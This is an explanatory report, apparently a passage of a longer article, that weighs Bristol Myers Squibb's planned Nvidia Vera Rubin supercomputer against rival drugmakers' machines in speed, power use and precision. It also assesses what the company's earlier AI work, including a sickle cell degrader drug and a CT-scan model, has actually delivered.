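The machine peaks at about 19 petaflops at 64-bit precision (FP64). One Rubin GPU is slightly slower at this precision than Nvidia's four-year-old H100, according to Briefly's *How Nvidia is using emulation to turn AI FLOPS into FP64*. Nvidia has used most of Rubin's extra transistors to speed up the lower-precision arithmetic that AI models need.

Software can recover some of the lost 64-bit speed by building a 64-bit answer from many low-precision multiplications, a technique called emulation. NVIDIA's datasheet lists up to 200 teraflops per GPU with emulation (a teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop), which would give BMS up to 115 petaflops. That rate applies only to multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Some quantum chemistry programs spend much of their time multiplying matrices, but a simulation of a drug moving in a protein's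 pocket mostly calculates forces between pairs of atoms, so emulation would help it much less.

NVIDIA also projects that four Rubin GPUs will run engineering simulations three to four times as fast as four Grace Hopper chips, which use the GPU design from two generations earlier. The tests cover airflow, blood flow, and oil and gas exploration. None simulates molecules, so they are only a rough guide to the speedup BMS's chemists can expect.

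On 16 November 2026, Nvidia announced Rubin HPC, a chip better suited to simulation. It will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, the general-purpose circuits that run simulations, compared with about 28,000 in the Rubin GPU (Deutscher, 2026, *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries*). Nvidia plans to ship it in 2028, at least a year after BMS expects to start using its machine. A company that mainly wanted faster simulation would have a reason to wait, but the chips BMS ordered are better suited to its planned AI work.

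### How long a training run would take

The time needed to train a model is

training time = total operations ÷ (number of GPUs × peak rate per GPU × fraction of peak achieved)

The number of operations needed to train a model depends on the model's size and the amount of data. A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, a run of 10^24 operations could train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens. For a protein model, a token is typically one amino acid.

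At FP8, 576 GPUs have a combined peak of 1.008 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would take about 28 hours. No real run reaches the peak, because GPUs lose time waiting for data, exchanging results and recovering from faults. At 40% of the peak, the run would take 2.9 days.

BMS has not published what fraction it achieves, so the 20% and 40% in this table are assumptions.

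| Precision | At 20% of peak | At 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 5.7 ÷ 2 = 2.9 days | 1.4 days |
| FP8 | 5.7 days | 2.9 days |
| FP16 or BF16 | 25 days | 13 days |

The choice of precision changes the run time more than any plausible improvement in the software. The table assumes that one team has the whole machine. With two of the eight racks, the FP8 run at 40% would take 11.5 days instead of 2.9. BMS has promised every scientist access without waiting, so its largest training runs will have to share the machine with everyone else's predictions.

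BMS could still repeat a run of this size several times a year, which matters because developers rarely get a large model right on the first attempt. The formula only measures how quickly BMS can train a model, and one that trains in three days can still make poor predictions.

### Power and cooling

A Vera Rubin rack at its highest setting has a design power of 227 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA's documentation for data centre designers, so eight racks come to 1.8 megawatts. Most of that power goes to the GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives a figure of 2,300 watts per GPU, at which the 72 in a rack would draw 166 of the 227 kilowatts.

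Fans can't easily remove that much heat from one rack, so liquid carries it away from the chips. A heat exchanger passes the heat to a second loop of pipes, which takes it out of the building. The liquid can enter the rack at 45°C, warm enough for outdoor air to cool it in many places without a chiller. NVIDIA says a site in Ireland might need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona might need it for much of the year.

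The design power is an upper limit for planning, and NVIDIA warns that it does not predict what a rack will draw. The whole site also needs power for cooling, storage and the network. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 megawatts for 1,152 GPUs, which implies 2.5 megawatts for BMS's 576. NVIDIA fits 40,000 GPUs into 100 megawatts by limiting and sharing power among them, which implies 1.4 megawatts for BMS's system.

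A reasonable estimate falls between the two. If the racks draw 70% of their design power on average and the rest of the site adds a fifth to that, the total is about 1.5 megawatts. Over a year, that comes to 13.4 million kilowatt-hours, about as much as 1,200 American homes use. Running at Supermicro's 2.5 megawatts all year would take 21.9 million kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity under the middle estimate would cost $1.3 million a year, or about $2,300 per GPU. That is within the $6,000 assumed earlier for running each GPU for a year.

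### Ten times the performance per megawatt?

BMS and Nvidia say the new system will deliver up to ten times the performance per megawatt, but accounts of the deal differ on what the system is being compared with. BMS's announcement, as reproduced in SynBioBeta's *Bristol Myers Squibb to Build the Most Powerful AI Factory*, compares it with "its predecessor". Indian Pharma Post's *Bristol Myers Squibb builds life sciences' most powerful AI factory with NVIDIA* (2026) takes this to mean Nvidia's previous generation of chips, while American Pharmaceutical Review's *Bristol Myers Squibb Expands NVIDIA AI Infrastructure to Support Drug Discovery* takes it to mean BMS's old system. Nvidia compares it with "the infrastructure it replaces", even though BMS is keeping its old system.

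The figure matches a claim in NVIDIA's datasheet, where NVIDIA compares the new rack with the GB200, a rack from the previous Blackwell generation. The comparison is for running Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large language model, with long questions and long answers. NVIDIA measures tokens per second per megawatt at different response speeds, and "up to" ten times presumably refers to the response speed at which the new rack has the greatest advantage. NVIDIA made the same claim in June and on its current page, although it lowered the listed memory and link speeds in between.

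Published hardware figures suggest a smaller gain on other work. NVIDIA lists a design power of 1.2 megawatts for the previous-generation SuperPOD unit, which has eight racks according to *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD GB200 Reference Architecture* (2026). That is 150 kilowatts per rack, and a Vera Rubin rack needs about 1.5 times as much for the same number of GPUs. Each new GPU's peak rate is 5 times the previous generation's for FP4 inference and 3.5 times for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. NVIDIA's datasheet comparison with Hopper, the GPU design before Blackwell, assumes 1,800 watts for each new GPU and 700 for each Hopper GPU.

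Dividing each gain in speed by the increase in power gives the gain per megawatt.

| Older chip and task | Gain in speed per GPU | Increase in power per GPU | Gain per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, peak FP4 inference | 5 times | 1.5 times | 3.3 times |
| Blackwell, peak FP4 training | 3.5 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Blackwell, NVIDIA's projection for training a very large model | 4 times | 1.5 times | 2.6 times |
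| Hopper, four AI tasks including AlphaFold | 4 to 8 times | 2.6 times | 1.6 to 3.1 times |
| Hopper, engineering simulations | 3 to 4 times | 2.6 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times |

These are rough estimates. The 1.2 megawatts for the Blackwell unit may include equipment outside the eight racks, which would make the new system look better than it is. The Hopper rows count only the power of the GPUs, and they come from a smaller Rubin system with four GPUs. Real programs can also speed up by more than the increase in peak rates, because the new memory and links reduce waiting.

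A tenfold gain is therefore plausible for a huge language model at a well-chosen speed, but BMS is unlikely to see it across its research. A model that fits on one GPU gains little from the links that help a huge model run efficiently across a rack. The Hopper comparison may be the most relevant to BMS's old machine, which executives described as two or three generations behind.

While both systems run, the new machine will add roughly 13 million kilowatt-hours a year to the company's electricity use, even though it is more efficient. BMS could offset some of that by moving work to the new GPUs and turning off the old ones when demand is low. If the new system does three times as much work per megawatt, each job it takes over would need a third of the electricity.

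## Is it the most powerful computer in the drug industry?

When it starts up in 2027, BMS's machine will probably be the fastest single computer that any drug company owns for 4-bit and 8-bit AI work, but it won't lead on every measure. Roche has several times as many GPUs, and Eli Lilly's machine is about as fast in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. A machine that the biotechnology company Recursion installed in 2024 has a higher peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic.

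### Three claims in nine months

Eli Lilly's *Lilly partners with NVIDIA to build the industry's most powerful AI supercomputer* announced "the most powerful supercomputer owned and operated by a pharmaceutical company" on 28 October 2025. The machine, LillyPod, was the first SuperPOD to use Nvidia's DGX B300, a computer with eight GPUs from Blackwell Ultra, the generation just before Rubin. It sits in Lilly's own buildings and uses the existing chilled water supply. According to NVIDIA's *Now Live*, LillyPod has 1,016 GPUs on one network and took four months to assemble.

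Eli Lilly opened LillyPod on 25 February 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *Eli Lilly's LillyPod supercomputer goes live with 1,016 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). By June the company was telling Buntz that LillyPod had begun to change how its staff worked. Its website now calls LillyPod the most powerful supercomputer in the pharmaceutical industry, without limiting the claim to machines that drug companies own and operate.

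On 16 March, less than three weeks after the opening, the Swiss drugmaker Roche (2026) said it had "the pharmaceutical industry's largest announced hybrid-cloud AI factory". It is a hybrid because 2,176 of its more than 3,500 Blackwell GPUs are at Roche's own sites in the United States and Europe, and the rest come from cloud providers. Roche described the system as already operating, but did not say how many of the new GPUs were in use.

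BMS followed on 20 July with a release, quoted by Fierce Biotech, that called its machine the "most powerful and energy-efficient single-owned Nvidia infrastructure in life sciences". The machine has only 576 GPUs, but they are a generation newer. It is the only one of the three that isn't running yet, so LillyPod will stay ahead of it for at least a few more weeks.

BMS has not explained what "single-owned" means. The phrase excludes Roche's cloud GPUs, and "Nvidia infrastructure" excludes any machine built on another company's chips. Neither phrase specifies who will run the system. Equinix manages the first BMS SuperPOD. If it also manages the second, Lilly could still claim the most powerful machine that a drugmaker both owns and operates.

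Rory Kelleher of Nvidia told PharmaVoice that BMS will have the industry's most advanced supercomputer when measured by operations per second. Other pharma companies, he said, "measure it by the number of GPUs" or by "one single system". That fairly describes how the claims differ, but Nvidia supplied all three companies and benefits from each announcement. In January, NVIDIA (2026) called Lilly's system the most powerful in biopharma. Kelleher also did not say what numerical precision he was using to count operations, which changes the result.

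### What Lilly's 9,000 petaflops means

Nvidia says LillyPod delivers more than 9,000 petaflops of "AI performance". The company doesn't state the precision there, but its specifications for the DGX B300 make it possible to work it out. NVIDIA lists three rates for each eight-GPU computer:

- 144 petaflops at FP4, sparse
- 108 petaflops at FP4, dense
- 72 petaflops at FP8

Sparse rates count skipped multiplications by zero, which dense rates leave out. LillyPod's 1,016 GPUs make up 127 of these computers, which total 9,144 petaflops at the FP8 rate of 72 petaflops each. The FP4 rates would give 18,288 petaflops (sparse) or 13,716 (dense), so Nvidia's figure for Lilly is almost certainly the FP8 rate.

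It is harder to tell whether that FP8 rate is sparse or dense, because Nvidia's pages conflict. Nvidia states in its specifications for a rack of the same generation of chips that such rates include sparsity unless otherwise noted. But it labels the same FP8 rate "without sparsity" on another page for the same rack.

Nvidia's figure of 720 petaflops for 72 GPUs appears to be sparse. It works out at 10 petaflops per GPU, and Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputer hardware, lists about 5 per GPU for dense FP8 in the rack version and 10 for sparse. Nvidia also lists 72 petaflops for the older B200 computer at both FP8 and dense FP4. These chips normally do dense FP4 twice as fast as dense FP8, so the FP8 figure must include skipped zeros.

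Halving Lilly's figure gives about 4.6 exaflops of dense FP8. The BMS machine delivers 2.2 times as much, at 10.1 exaflops, a figure Nvidia labels dense. Comparing the largest advertised numbers, 9 exaflops for Lilly and 28.8 for BMS, would make the BMS machine seem more than three times as fast. If Nvidia's "without sparsity" label on Lilly's figure were correct, Lilly would have 9.1 exaflops and BMS would be only 10% ahead.

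### The comparison at each precision

The speeds in the table are each company's GPU count multiplied by the rate per GPU that NVIDIA publishes for its Rubin, Blackwell or older Hopper chips. All are theoretical peaks, in exaflops unless the row says petaflops.

| Measure | Lilly | Roche, own sites | Roche, with cloud | BMS (2027) | Recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1,016 | 2,176 | 3,500+ | 576 | 504 |
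| FP4, sparse | 18.3 | 39.2 | 63.0 | 28.8 | – |
| FP4, dense | 13.7 | 19.6 to 29.4 | 31.5 to 47.3 | 20.2 | – |
| FP8, dense | 4.6 | 9.8 | 15.8 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| FP16, dense | 2.3 | 4.9 | 7.9 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| FP32 (petaflops) | 76 | 163 | 263 | 75 | 34 |
| FP64 (petaflops) | 1.3 | 2.7 to 81 | 4.4 to 130 | 19 | 34 |

Roche's speeds are estimates because the company said only that its GPUs were Blackwell chips. The table assumes they are in eight-GPU computers, either the B200 or the newer B300. Both have the same FP8 rate, so the FP8 row doesn't depend on which one Roche bought. The FP4 and FP64 rows show ranges because the B300 is 50% faster at dense FP4 but about 30 times slower at FP64, where Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit circuits.

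Roche's totals also depend on which Blackwell chips it has. Nvidia sells slower ones for workstations, which would lower the totals. The version in 72-GPU racks is about 11% faster at FP8 than the one in eight-GPU computers, and 2,176 chips at that speed would give Roche 10.9 exaflops, more than BMS. Roche can't have bought only full racks, since 2,176 isn't divisible by 72, but it could have a mixture.

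BMS leads Lilly only at low precision. Its machine is 2.2 times as fast as Lilly's at FP8 and about 1.5 times as fast at FP4, but the two are within 1% of each other at FP16, and Lilly's is 2% ahead at FP32. Each of BMS's Rubin GPUs is 3.9 times as fast as one of Lilly's at FP8 but only 1.8 times as fast at FP16. BMS has 57% as many GPUs, which cancels out the smaller gain at FP16.

The number format matters for drug research because some of its models, such as AlphaFold, use 16-bit numbers. A training run of 10^24 operations at 40% of peak speed would take BMS 2.9 days and Lilly 6.3 days with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, it would take each company about 13 days. BMS will have no advantage in peak speed for docking and much of molecular simulation, which use 32-bit numbers.

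BMS also claimed to have the most energy-efficient system. Nvidia lists about 14 kilowatts for each DGX B300, so LillyPod's 127 computers would draw about 1.8 megawatts, the same as BMS's eight racks are designed to draw. BMS therefore gets 2.2 times as much FP8 arithmetic per megawatt as LillyPod, but about the same FP16. The claim is reasonable for models that work at 8 bits or fewer.

BMS has 3% more dense FP8 compute than Roche has on its own sites, but that difference is well within the uncertainty about Roche's chips. Roche leads at sparse FP4, FP16 and FP32 even without its cloud GPUs, and with them it leads at FP8 too. Kelleher's claim about operations per second therefore holds against Roche only if single machines are compared, or narrowly at dense FP8 if cloud GPUs are excluded. The table leaves out BMS's older SuperPOD, which would add a little to the company's total.

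### One machine or several?

Roche has the most GPUs in total, but they are spread across at least two continents and the cloud. They can't work on one large model as a single machine would, though they can run separate jobs such as docking at the same time. For a company with many scientists and mostly small jobs, the total may be a better measure than the size of the biggest machine.

Roche has not published how many GPUs each site has. If it had only two sites, at least one would have 1,088 or more GPUs, which is more than LillyPod has. Those GPUs would count as one machine only if they shared a fast network. So it isn't certain that Lilly owns even the largest single system now running.

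LillyPod and the BMS machine are both single systems, but they group their GPUs differently. Nvidia's fast NVLink connections join eight GPUs in each of Lilly's computers and 72 in each of BMS's racks. Each Lilly computer therefore has 2.1 terabytes of closely connected GPU memory, and each BMS rack has 20.7 terabytes. At 16 bytes per parameter, a Lilly computer could hold a model with about 130 billion parameters during training, and a BMS rack could hold one with about 1.3 trillion, not counting the memory needed for the training examples.

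Lilly can train larger models by splitting them across several computers, but the slower network between those computers will then delay the work more often. LillyPod has more GPU memory in total, over 290 terabytes compared with about 166 for BMS. That helps when many people use the machine at once or a job involves a lot of data. Nvidia gives the example of Lilly's genomics team, which has 700 terabytes of data to analyse.

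BMS's design is therefore better for training one very large model at low precision. For a mix of smaller jobs, the gap between the two machines is narrower than the headline speeds suggest. Lilly's scientists have been using LillyPod since February.

### Recursion's measured result

The announcements from Lilly, Roche and BMS contain no measured speeds. Recursion, in Salt Lake City, has a measured speed for its BioHive-2 machine, which appears on the TOP500. This list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a huge set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. BioHive-2 reached 23.3 petaflops and entered the list at number 35 in June 2024, according to TOP500's *Recursion*. That is 68% of its theoretical peak of 34.2 petaflops.

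When Recursion announced the completion of BioHive-2, it said the machine was the fastest supercomputer wholly owned and operated by any pharmaceutical company, "based on available data" (*Recursion Announces Completion of NVIDIA-Powered BioHive-2, the Largest Supercomputer in Pharmaceutical Industry*, Drug Development & Delivery). Lilly made almost the same claim for LillyPod the following year.

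Kelleher's *Drug Discovery, STAT! NVIDIA, Recursion Speed Pharma R&D With AI Supercomputer* puts BioHive-2's AI performance at 2 exaflops. That matches the combined rate of its 504 H100 GPUs for sparse 8-bit (FP8) calculations and is 86 times the machine's speed in the 64-bit TOP500 test.

At 64 bits, BioHive-2's measured speed is higher than the theoretical peak of the BMS machine (19 petaflops) and far higher than LillyPod's (1.3). The BMS machine might still do better in the TOP500 test, which consists mostly of multiplying matrices, because emulation could raise its peak for that task to 115 petaflops. The test is a poor guide to how well a machine would train a protein model, because that training doesn't need 64 bits.

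BioHive-2's speed hasn't changed, but it has fallen steadily down the TOP500 list as others install faster machines, reaching number 76 in November 2025. In June 2026 the machine at number 89 ran at 23.8 petaflops, according to TOP500, so BioHive-2 would now rank below it. The leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.2 exaflops, about 94 times BioHive-2's speed, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

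Even a measured speed depends on the test. LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, whose test moves much more data for each calculation, as many real simulations do. It ran at 22 petaflops in that test, 1% of its speed in the main one. A drug company's own programs would be a better test than either, and BMS could run the same programs on its old and new machines in 2027.

### Amgen, Novo Nordisk and newer plans

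Two other large drugmakers have access to sizeable Nvidia machines, but neither claims to have the industry's most powerful computer. In 2024 Amgen announced Freyja, a SuperPOD at its Icelandic subsidiary, deCODE genetics. Freyja has 248 H100 GPUs, about half as many as BioHive-2, and Amgen intended it mainly for studying human genetic data.

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, can use Gefion, a supercomputer in Denmark with 1,528 H100 GPUs. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the company, paid for most of it, and Denmark's state investment fund paid for the rest. Gefion peaks at about 3.1 exaflops of dense FP8, two-thirds of LillyPod's rate, but Novo Nordisk shares it with universities and other companies. Novo Nordisk and Roche are among the companies already working with Nvidia on systems that design molecules, test them in the laboratory and learn from the results, according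 to pharmaphorum's *Lilly partners NVIDIA to build 'most powerful' supercomputer*.

No drugmaker appears to have announced a larger machine between August and early December 2026, although smaller purchases could easily have been missed. Lilly may be the first to pass BMS. In January it announced a joint laboratory with Nvidia that is expected to spend up to $1 billion over five years on staff, infrastructure and computing, including Vera Rubin chips.

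Lilly would need only five Vera Rubin racks to bring its total above BMS's at FP8. At the $70,000 per GPU assumed earlier, they would cost about $25 million, a small part of that budget. BMS could lose its lead in total speed soon after its machine starts up, or even before.

### Small next to an AI company's cluster

All these machines are small by the standards of the AI industry. Nvidia's standard design for a full Vera Rubin installation has 1,152 GPUs, according to James's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, and BMS bought half that many. Nvidia is working with the Japanese company Noetra on a national site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. Lilly, Roche and BMS together have or have ordered about 5,100 GPUs, less than a fifth as many, and most of those are older chips.

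AI companies' own clusters are larger still. In 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had about 200,000 GPUs at its Colossus site in Memphis. Most were Hopper chips, which do about 2 petaflops each at dense FP8. Together, the GPUs could do roughly 400 exaflops, or 40 times the BMS machine's peak. xAI built the site more than a year before BMS expects to switch on its system.

Newer sites have faster chips and more power. Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt site list 40,000 Rubin GPUs and 700 exaflops of dense FP8, about 70 times what BMS will have. OpenAI, Meta and others have planned sites of a gigawatt or more. At Nvidia's ratio of chips to power, one gigawatt would support 400,000 Rubin GPUs, about 700 times as many as BMS ordered.

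The 10^24-operation training run that would take BMS 2.9 days would take about an hour on the 100-megawatt site, if engineers could divide the work efficiently among so many GPUs. At the assumed price, BMS's order comes to about $40 million, or 0.2% of the $20 billion in Vera Rubin systems that Nvidia sold in the first quarter it shipped them.

A drugmaker therefore can't compete with AI companies at training general-purpose language models. BMS isn't trying to, and uses Anthropic's Claude instead. The models of molecules and patients that it wants to build can be far smaller.

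## What has the company's first Nvidia system delivered?

BMS has been training models of molecules, scans and patients on its first SuperPOD since March 2024. The company and Nvidia credit AI with speeding up several stages of work, from choosing targets to reading scans, and with a sickle cell drug now in human trials, but they give few measurements. Many of the claims are about AI at BMS in general, which was spreading before the SuperPOD existed, and BMS probably designed the sickle cell drug before it switched the machine on.

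### Predict First

The broadest change is in how chemists decide which molecules to make. Under a policy BMS calls Predict First, models estimate several properties of a proposed molecule, and chemists make it only if the predictions look good enough. Payal Sheth told NVIDIA that this helps "to weed out molecules" that would miss a project's goals. Mike Ellis, who heads discovery and development sciences at BMS, told PharmaVoice in 2025 that his teams also choose molecules based on what they will learn from the tests, instead of making many that differ only slightly.

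In an invented example, a team wants a pill that destroys a harmful protein, and its models have scored five possible molecules. Chemists will make only those that pass all three cut-offs.

| Molecule | Harmful protein destroyed (at least 80%) | Drug left after an hour with liver enzymes (at least 50%) | Loss of a protein the body needs (at most 10%) | Make it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 5% | No |
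| B | 85% | 60% | 8% | Yes |
| C | 90% | 70% | 25% | No |
| D | 70% | 80% | 3% | No |
| E | 82% | 55% | 9% | Yes |

Molecule A is the best at destroying the harmful protein, but the liver would break it down too quickly. The two molecules that pass aren't the best on any single property. A chemist who improved one property at a time could easily have overlooked them.

The benefit depends on how accurate the predictions are. Suppose a team has 1,000 ideas, of which 20 would meet all three goals, and the models pass half of the good ones and 5% of the rest. The chemists would then make 59 molecules (10 good and 49 bad), and about one in six would succeed. If they chose at random, they would need to make about 500 to get 10 good ones. But by using the models, they would also miss the other 10 good molecules, and they wouldn't know it unless they made some of the rejected ones as a check.

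BMS has mainly reported how many of its teams use Predict First. According to PharmaVoice, the share of small-molecule programmes using it rose from 5% in 2021 to 100% by 2025, when BMS was also applying a similar approach to nearly half of its large-molecule experiments. By July 2026 the company was using it in most large-molecule programmes, according to EMJ GOLD's *BMS strengthens AI driven drug discovery*. These figures don't show how often the predictions were right, or whether teams now make fewer molecules for each drug candidate. Use of Predict First also began growing almost three years before the SuperPOD started work, though the machine may have helped more teams adopt it.

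### How a degrader works

Several of the company's claims involve protein degraders. Most drugs block a protein by binding to a pocket on its surface, but many proteins have no suitable pocket. A degrader makes the cell destroy the protein instead.

Cells have a disposal system for proteins they no longer need. Enzymes called E3 ligases attach a small tag, ubiquitin, to a protein, and a structure called the proteasome cuts up the tagged protein. A CELMoD, short for cereblon E3 ligase modulator, binds to cereblon, the part of one E3 ligase that picks out proteins for tagging. The drug changes cereblon's surface so that it binds to a protein it normally wouldn't. Once the cell has destroyed that protein, the same drug molecule can trigger the destruction of another.

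Small changes to a CELMoD can alter which proteins the cell destroys. The 2021 review *Molecular Mechanisms of Cereblon-Interacting Small Molecules in Multiple Myeloma Therapy* describes a compound, CC-885, that removes two proteins, GSPT1 and IKZF1. A related compound, CC-90009, removes GSPT1, which some leukaemia cells depend on, but leaves IKZF1 intact.

A bigger library of CELMoDs therefore gives BMS more chances to find one that removes a protein no other drug can reach. The company has expanded its library and found new targets by checking the compounds against the whole range of human proteins, according to Quartr's *Bristol-Myers Squibb Company (BMY) UBS Virtual Targeted Protein Degradation Day summary* (2026). NVIDIA says AI helped expand the library and that the new compounds could lead to medicines for a wider range of diseases.

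NVIDIA doesn't explain how AI helped. One plausible way is to train a model on which proteins each existing compound removes, then use it to pick untested compounds that might remove different ones. NVIDIA also doesn't say how many compounds were added or how many drug programmes resulted, so it is hard to tell whether AI made a large or small difference.

Some of the AI work may also have run on computers other than the SuperPOD. VantAI, a company that designs drugs with AI, announced a partnership with BMS on this type of degrader in February 2024, a month before the machine began operating. BMS's most advanced CELMoDs predate both the partnership and the machine. Mezigdomide, which is awaiting the FDA's decision, appears in the 2021 review under its code name, CC-92480.

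### The sickle cell drug

The best-documented result is BMS-986470, a CELMoD for sickle cell disease. This is an inherited disorder of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. In people with the disease, haemoglobin clumps into stiff fibres after releasing oxygen. The fibres bend the cells into rigid shapes that block small blood vessels, causing attacks of severe pain and damaging organs over time.

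Babies are born with a different form, fetal haemoglobin, which lacks the faulty part. The body mostly stops making it after birth because certain proteins switch off the gene for one of its components. In *Development of a ZBTB7A and Wiz Dual Degrading, HbF-Activating CELMoD™*, Rychak, Lui and colleagues (2024) set out to destroy such proteins so that the gene would switch back on. Their goal comes from earlier research suggesting that symptoms ease considerably if fetal haemoglobin makes up 30% of all haemoglobin and is present in at least 70% of red blood cells.

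The BMS team began with a phenotypic screen, in which scientists look for a useful effect without first choosing a target. They added CELMoDs to immature red blood cells from healthy donors and measured fetal haemoglobin. The compounds that raised it most destroyed two proteins, ZBTB7A and WIZ. The chemists then varied the compounds' structure extensively to find the best balance between destroying ZBTB7A and destroying WIZ, and arrived at BMS-986470.

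To check that both proteins mattered, the team altered the part of each that the drug causes cereblon to bind. Protecting either protein from the drug reduced the effect, and protecting both removed most of it. In immature red blood cells from healthy donors and patients, the drug raised fetal haemoglobin to more than 40% of total haemoglobin, and more than 90% of the cells contained some. That exceeds the goal and is significantly better than the results for hydroxyurea, the standard drug, in the same kinds of test.

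The drug also worked in animals. Mice that received the lowest effective dose had up to three times as much fetal haemoglobin as untreated mice. Monkeys that took the drug daily for 16 days made more of the fetal component and tolerated every dose.

Such results can be weaker in patients. An earlier pill, tovinontrine, also raised fetal haemoglobin in laboratory studies, but it raised patients' levels by an average of only 1.9 percentage points after four months, according to *Pharmacological Induction of Fetal Hemoglobin in β-Thalassemia and Sickle Cell Disease*. Tovinontrine acts on a different protein, so BMS-986470 could still do much better.

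### What the trial has reached

BMS began testing the drug in people on 17 July 2024. The company's trial page, *A Study to Evaluate BMS-986470 in Healthy Volunteers and Participants*, lists the combined Phase 1 and 2 trial as recruiting at 24 locations. UCSF and BiotechHunter publish copies of the US registry record under the same title. Planned enrolment is 184 people in BiotechHunter's copy from March 2026 and 224 in UCSF's copy from October. In March, BMS expected to finish collecting its main data in January 2027 and to end the trial that November.

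Healthy volunteers take the drug first so that researchers can find a safe dose. Some also take medicines that reduce stomach acid, to test whether these change how the body absorbs the drug. People with sickle cell disease then receive either the drug or a placebo, and in a later part they all receive the drug. Treatment lasts 28 or 126 days, according to the Health Research Authority's *CA2301019*, a summary for the British public.

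The trial mainly tests safety. BMS will also measure fetal haemoglobin, but none of these trial records contains results yet. The company has notified European regulators of two safety findings from animal studies, one in rats in November 2025 and one in monkeys in March 2026, according to CTIS's *A Phase 1/2a, First-in-human Study*, a copy of the trial's entry in the EU register. The public notices don't describe what went wrong. French regulators accepted a revised trial plan in May 2026, and the trial is still recruiting in France.

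### Would BMS have missed the drug without AI?

Robert Plenge told Erman that one experimental sickle cell treatment would probably not have been discovered without AI-enabled research. Ellis had described the discovery effort to PharmaVoice in more detail a year earlier. He said his chemists had been stuck on a "plateau" for months. They could achieve every property they wanted, but only "spread across five different molecules", and improving one property in a molecule tended to worsen another.

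BMS then added more computational scientists, models and software to the project. The team predicted the most important properties as a composite and began to design molecules unlike those it had tried before. Ellis said it passed the plateau within weeks. Neither executive named the drug, but BMS-986470 fits both accounts.

Ellis's story is good evidence that computation helped with lead optimisation, but weaker evidence for Plenge's claim, because a team stuck for months may still find an answer later. BMS also added people and software at the same time, so the experts might have made progress with the project's existing models.

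The original idea came from laboratory work. Rychak and colleagues credit the screen with finding the compounds that destroy both proteins. They don't credit AI with the design, and they mention predictive modelling once, to confirm which of the destroyed proteins accounted for the rise in fetal haemoglobin.

Scientists at Novartis, a rival drugmaker, made part of the same discovery. *A molecular glue degrader of the WIZ transcription factor* describes two of their compounds, which raise fetal haemoglobin by destroying WIZ. Like BMS, they found the compounds by screening a library of molecules that bind to cereblon. The paper came out in July 2024, according to the review *A Novel Paradigm for Targeting Challenging Targets*. BMS began its trial the same month.

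So even if BMS had found nothing, patients might still have had a drug of this kind to try. Plenge could be right in a narrower sense. The Novartis team reported compounds that act through WIZ, whereas BMS found that destroying ZBTB7A as well works better. Without the models, BMS might never have found a compound that destroys both proteins and has the other properties a pill needs.

The SuperPOD itself can have had little to do with it. The machine began operating only four months before the first volunteer could take the drug. Designing the molecule, manufacturing it, testing its safety in animals and getting permission for the trial normally take far longer. The trial's European registration number also begins with 2023, so BMS was apparently planning the trial before the machine was running. The models that got the team past its plateau probably ran on rented or older computers.

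### Learning to read scans

The SuperPOD's contribution is clearer for a model that reads medical scans, because BMS trained it on the machine. A CT scan is a stack of X-ray slices through the body. In cancer trials, radiologists compare scans taken months apart to see whether tumours are shrinking. BMS wanted the model to outline tumours and organs automatically, a task called segmentation.

Developers usually train such a model on scans that doctors have outlined by hand, which is slow and expensive. BMS did most of the training without outlines. Its researchers hid 80% to 90% of the image data in thousands of CT scans and trained the model to fill in the gaps, according to NVIDIA. If a scan has 300 slices of 512 by 512 points and 90% of them are hidden, the model receives about 8 million points and has to predict the other 71 million.

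The hidden points serve as the answers, so nobody has to label anything. To fill in most of a liver correctly, the model must learn what livers look like and what normally surrounds them. BMS then used public data to adapt this foundation model to outline organs and find cancer that has spread to the brain.

NVIDIA says the model matched human accuracy in detecting tumours and other lesions, and also measured muscle, fat and bone density. It gives no accuracy figures and cites no paper. In its older case study, NVIDIA said only that segmentation had become faster and more accurate and that the model performed strongly on public data. It did not compare the model with people.

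Researchers normally measure segmentation with an overlap score:

overlap = 2 × points in both outlines ÷ (points in the doctor's outline + points in the model's outline)

Suppose a doctor marks 1,000 points as tumour, the model marks 900, and 760 are in both outlines. The score is (2 × 760) ÷ (1,000 + 900), or 0.8. That matches human accuracy only if two doctors who outline the same tumours usually score no higher than 0.8 against each other. For detection, BMS would also need to report how many tumours the model missed and how many it marked where there were none. The test scans should come from hospitals whose images were not used in training, since scanners and settings differ.

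### Predicting how patients will do

BMS also trained models to predict what happens to cancer patients who take drugs that stimulate the immune system. These drugs help some patients greatly and others hardly at all. The researchers turned each patient's genetic data, lifestyle and treatment into a sequence and added outcomes such as survival and side effects. The models learn which outcomes tend to follow which histories, much as a language model learns which words tend to follow others. The training data came from the company's own trials, public datasets and scientific papers.

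In the older case study, NVIDIA said a BMS model predicted outcomes with "unprecedented accuracy". NVIDIA dropped that phrase from the newer version but kept the more modest claim that the models did better than standard transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Neither version includes a score.

Beating another AI model may not mean much. Researchers commonly score survival predictions by how often a model correctly picks which of two patients lives longer. Guessing would score 50%. If a standard transformer scored 60% and the BMS model 62%, the improvement would be of little use to a doctor. It would be more useful to compare the BMS model with the simple signs doctors already use, such as the stage of the cancer.

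Even an accurate survival model may not identify who should get a drug, because younger and fitter patients tend to live longer whichever treatment they receive. BMS would have to show in a randomised trial that the drug helped the patients the model picked more than it helped the others, comparing each group with similar patients who didn't take it.

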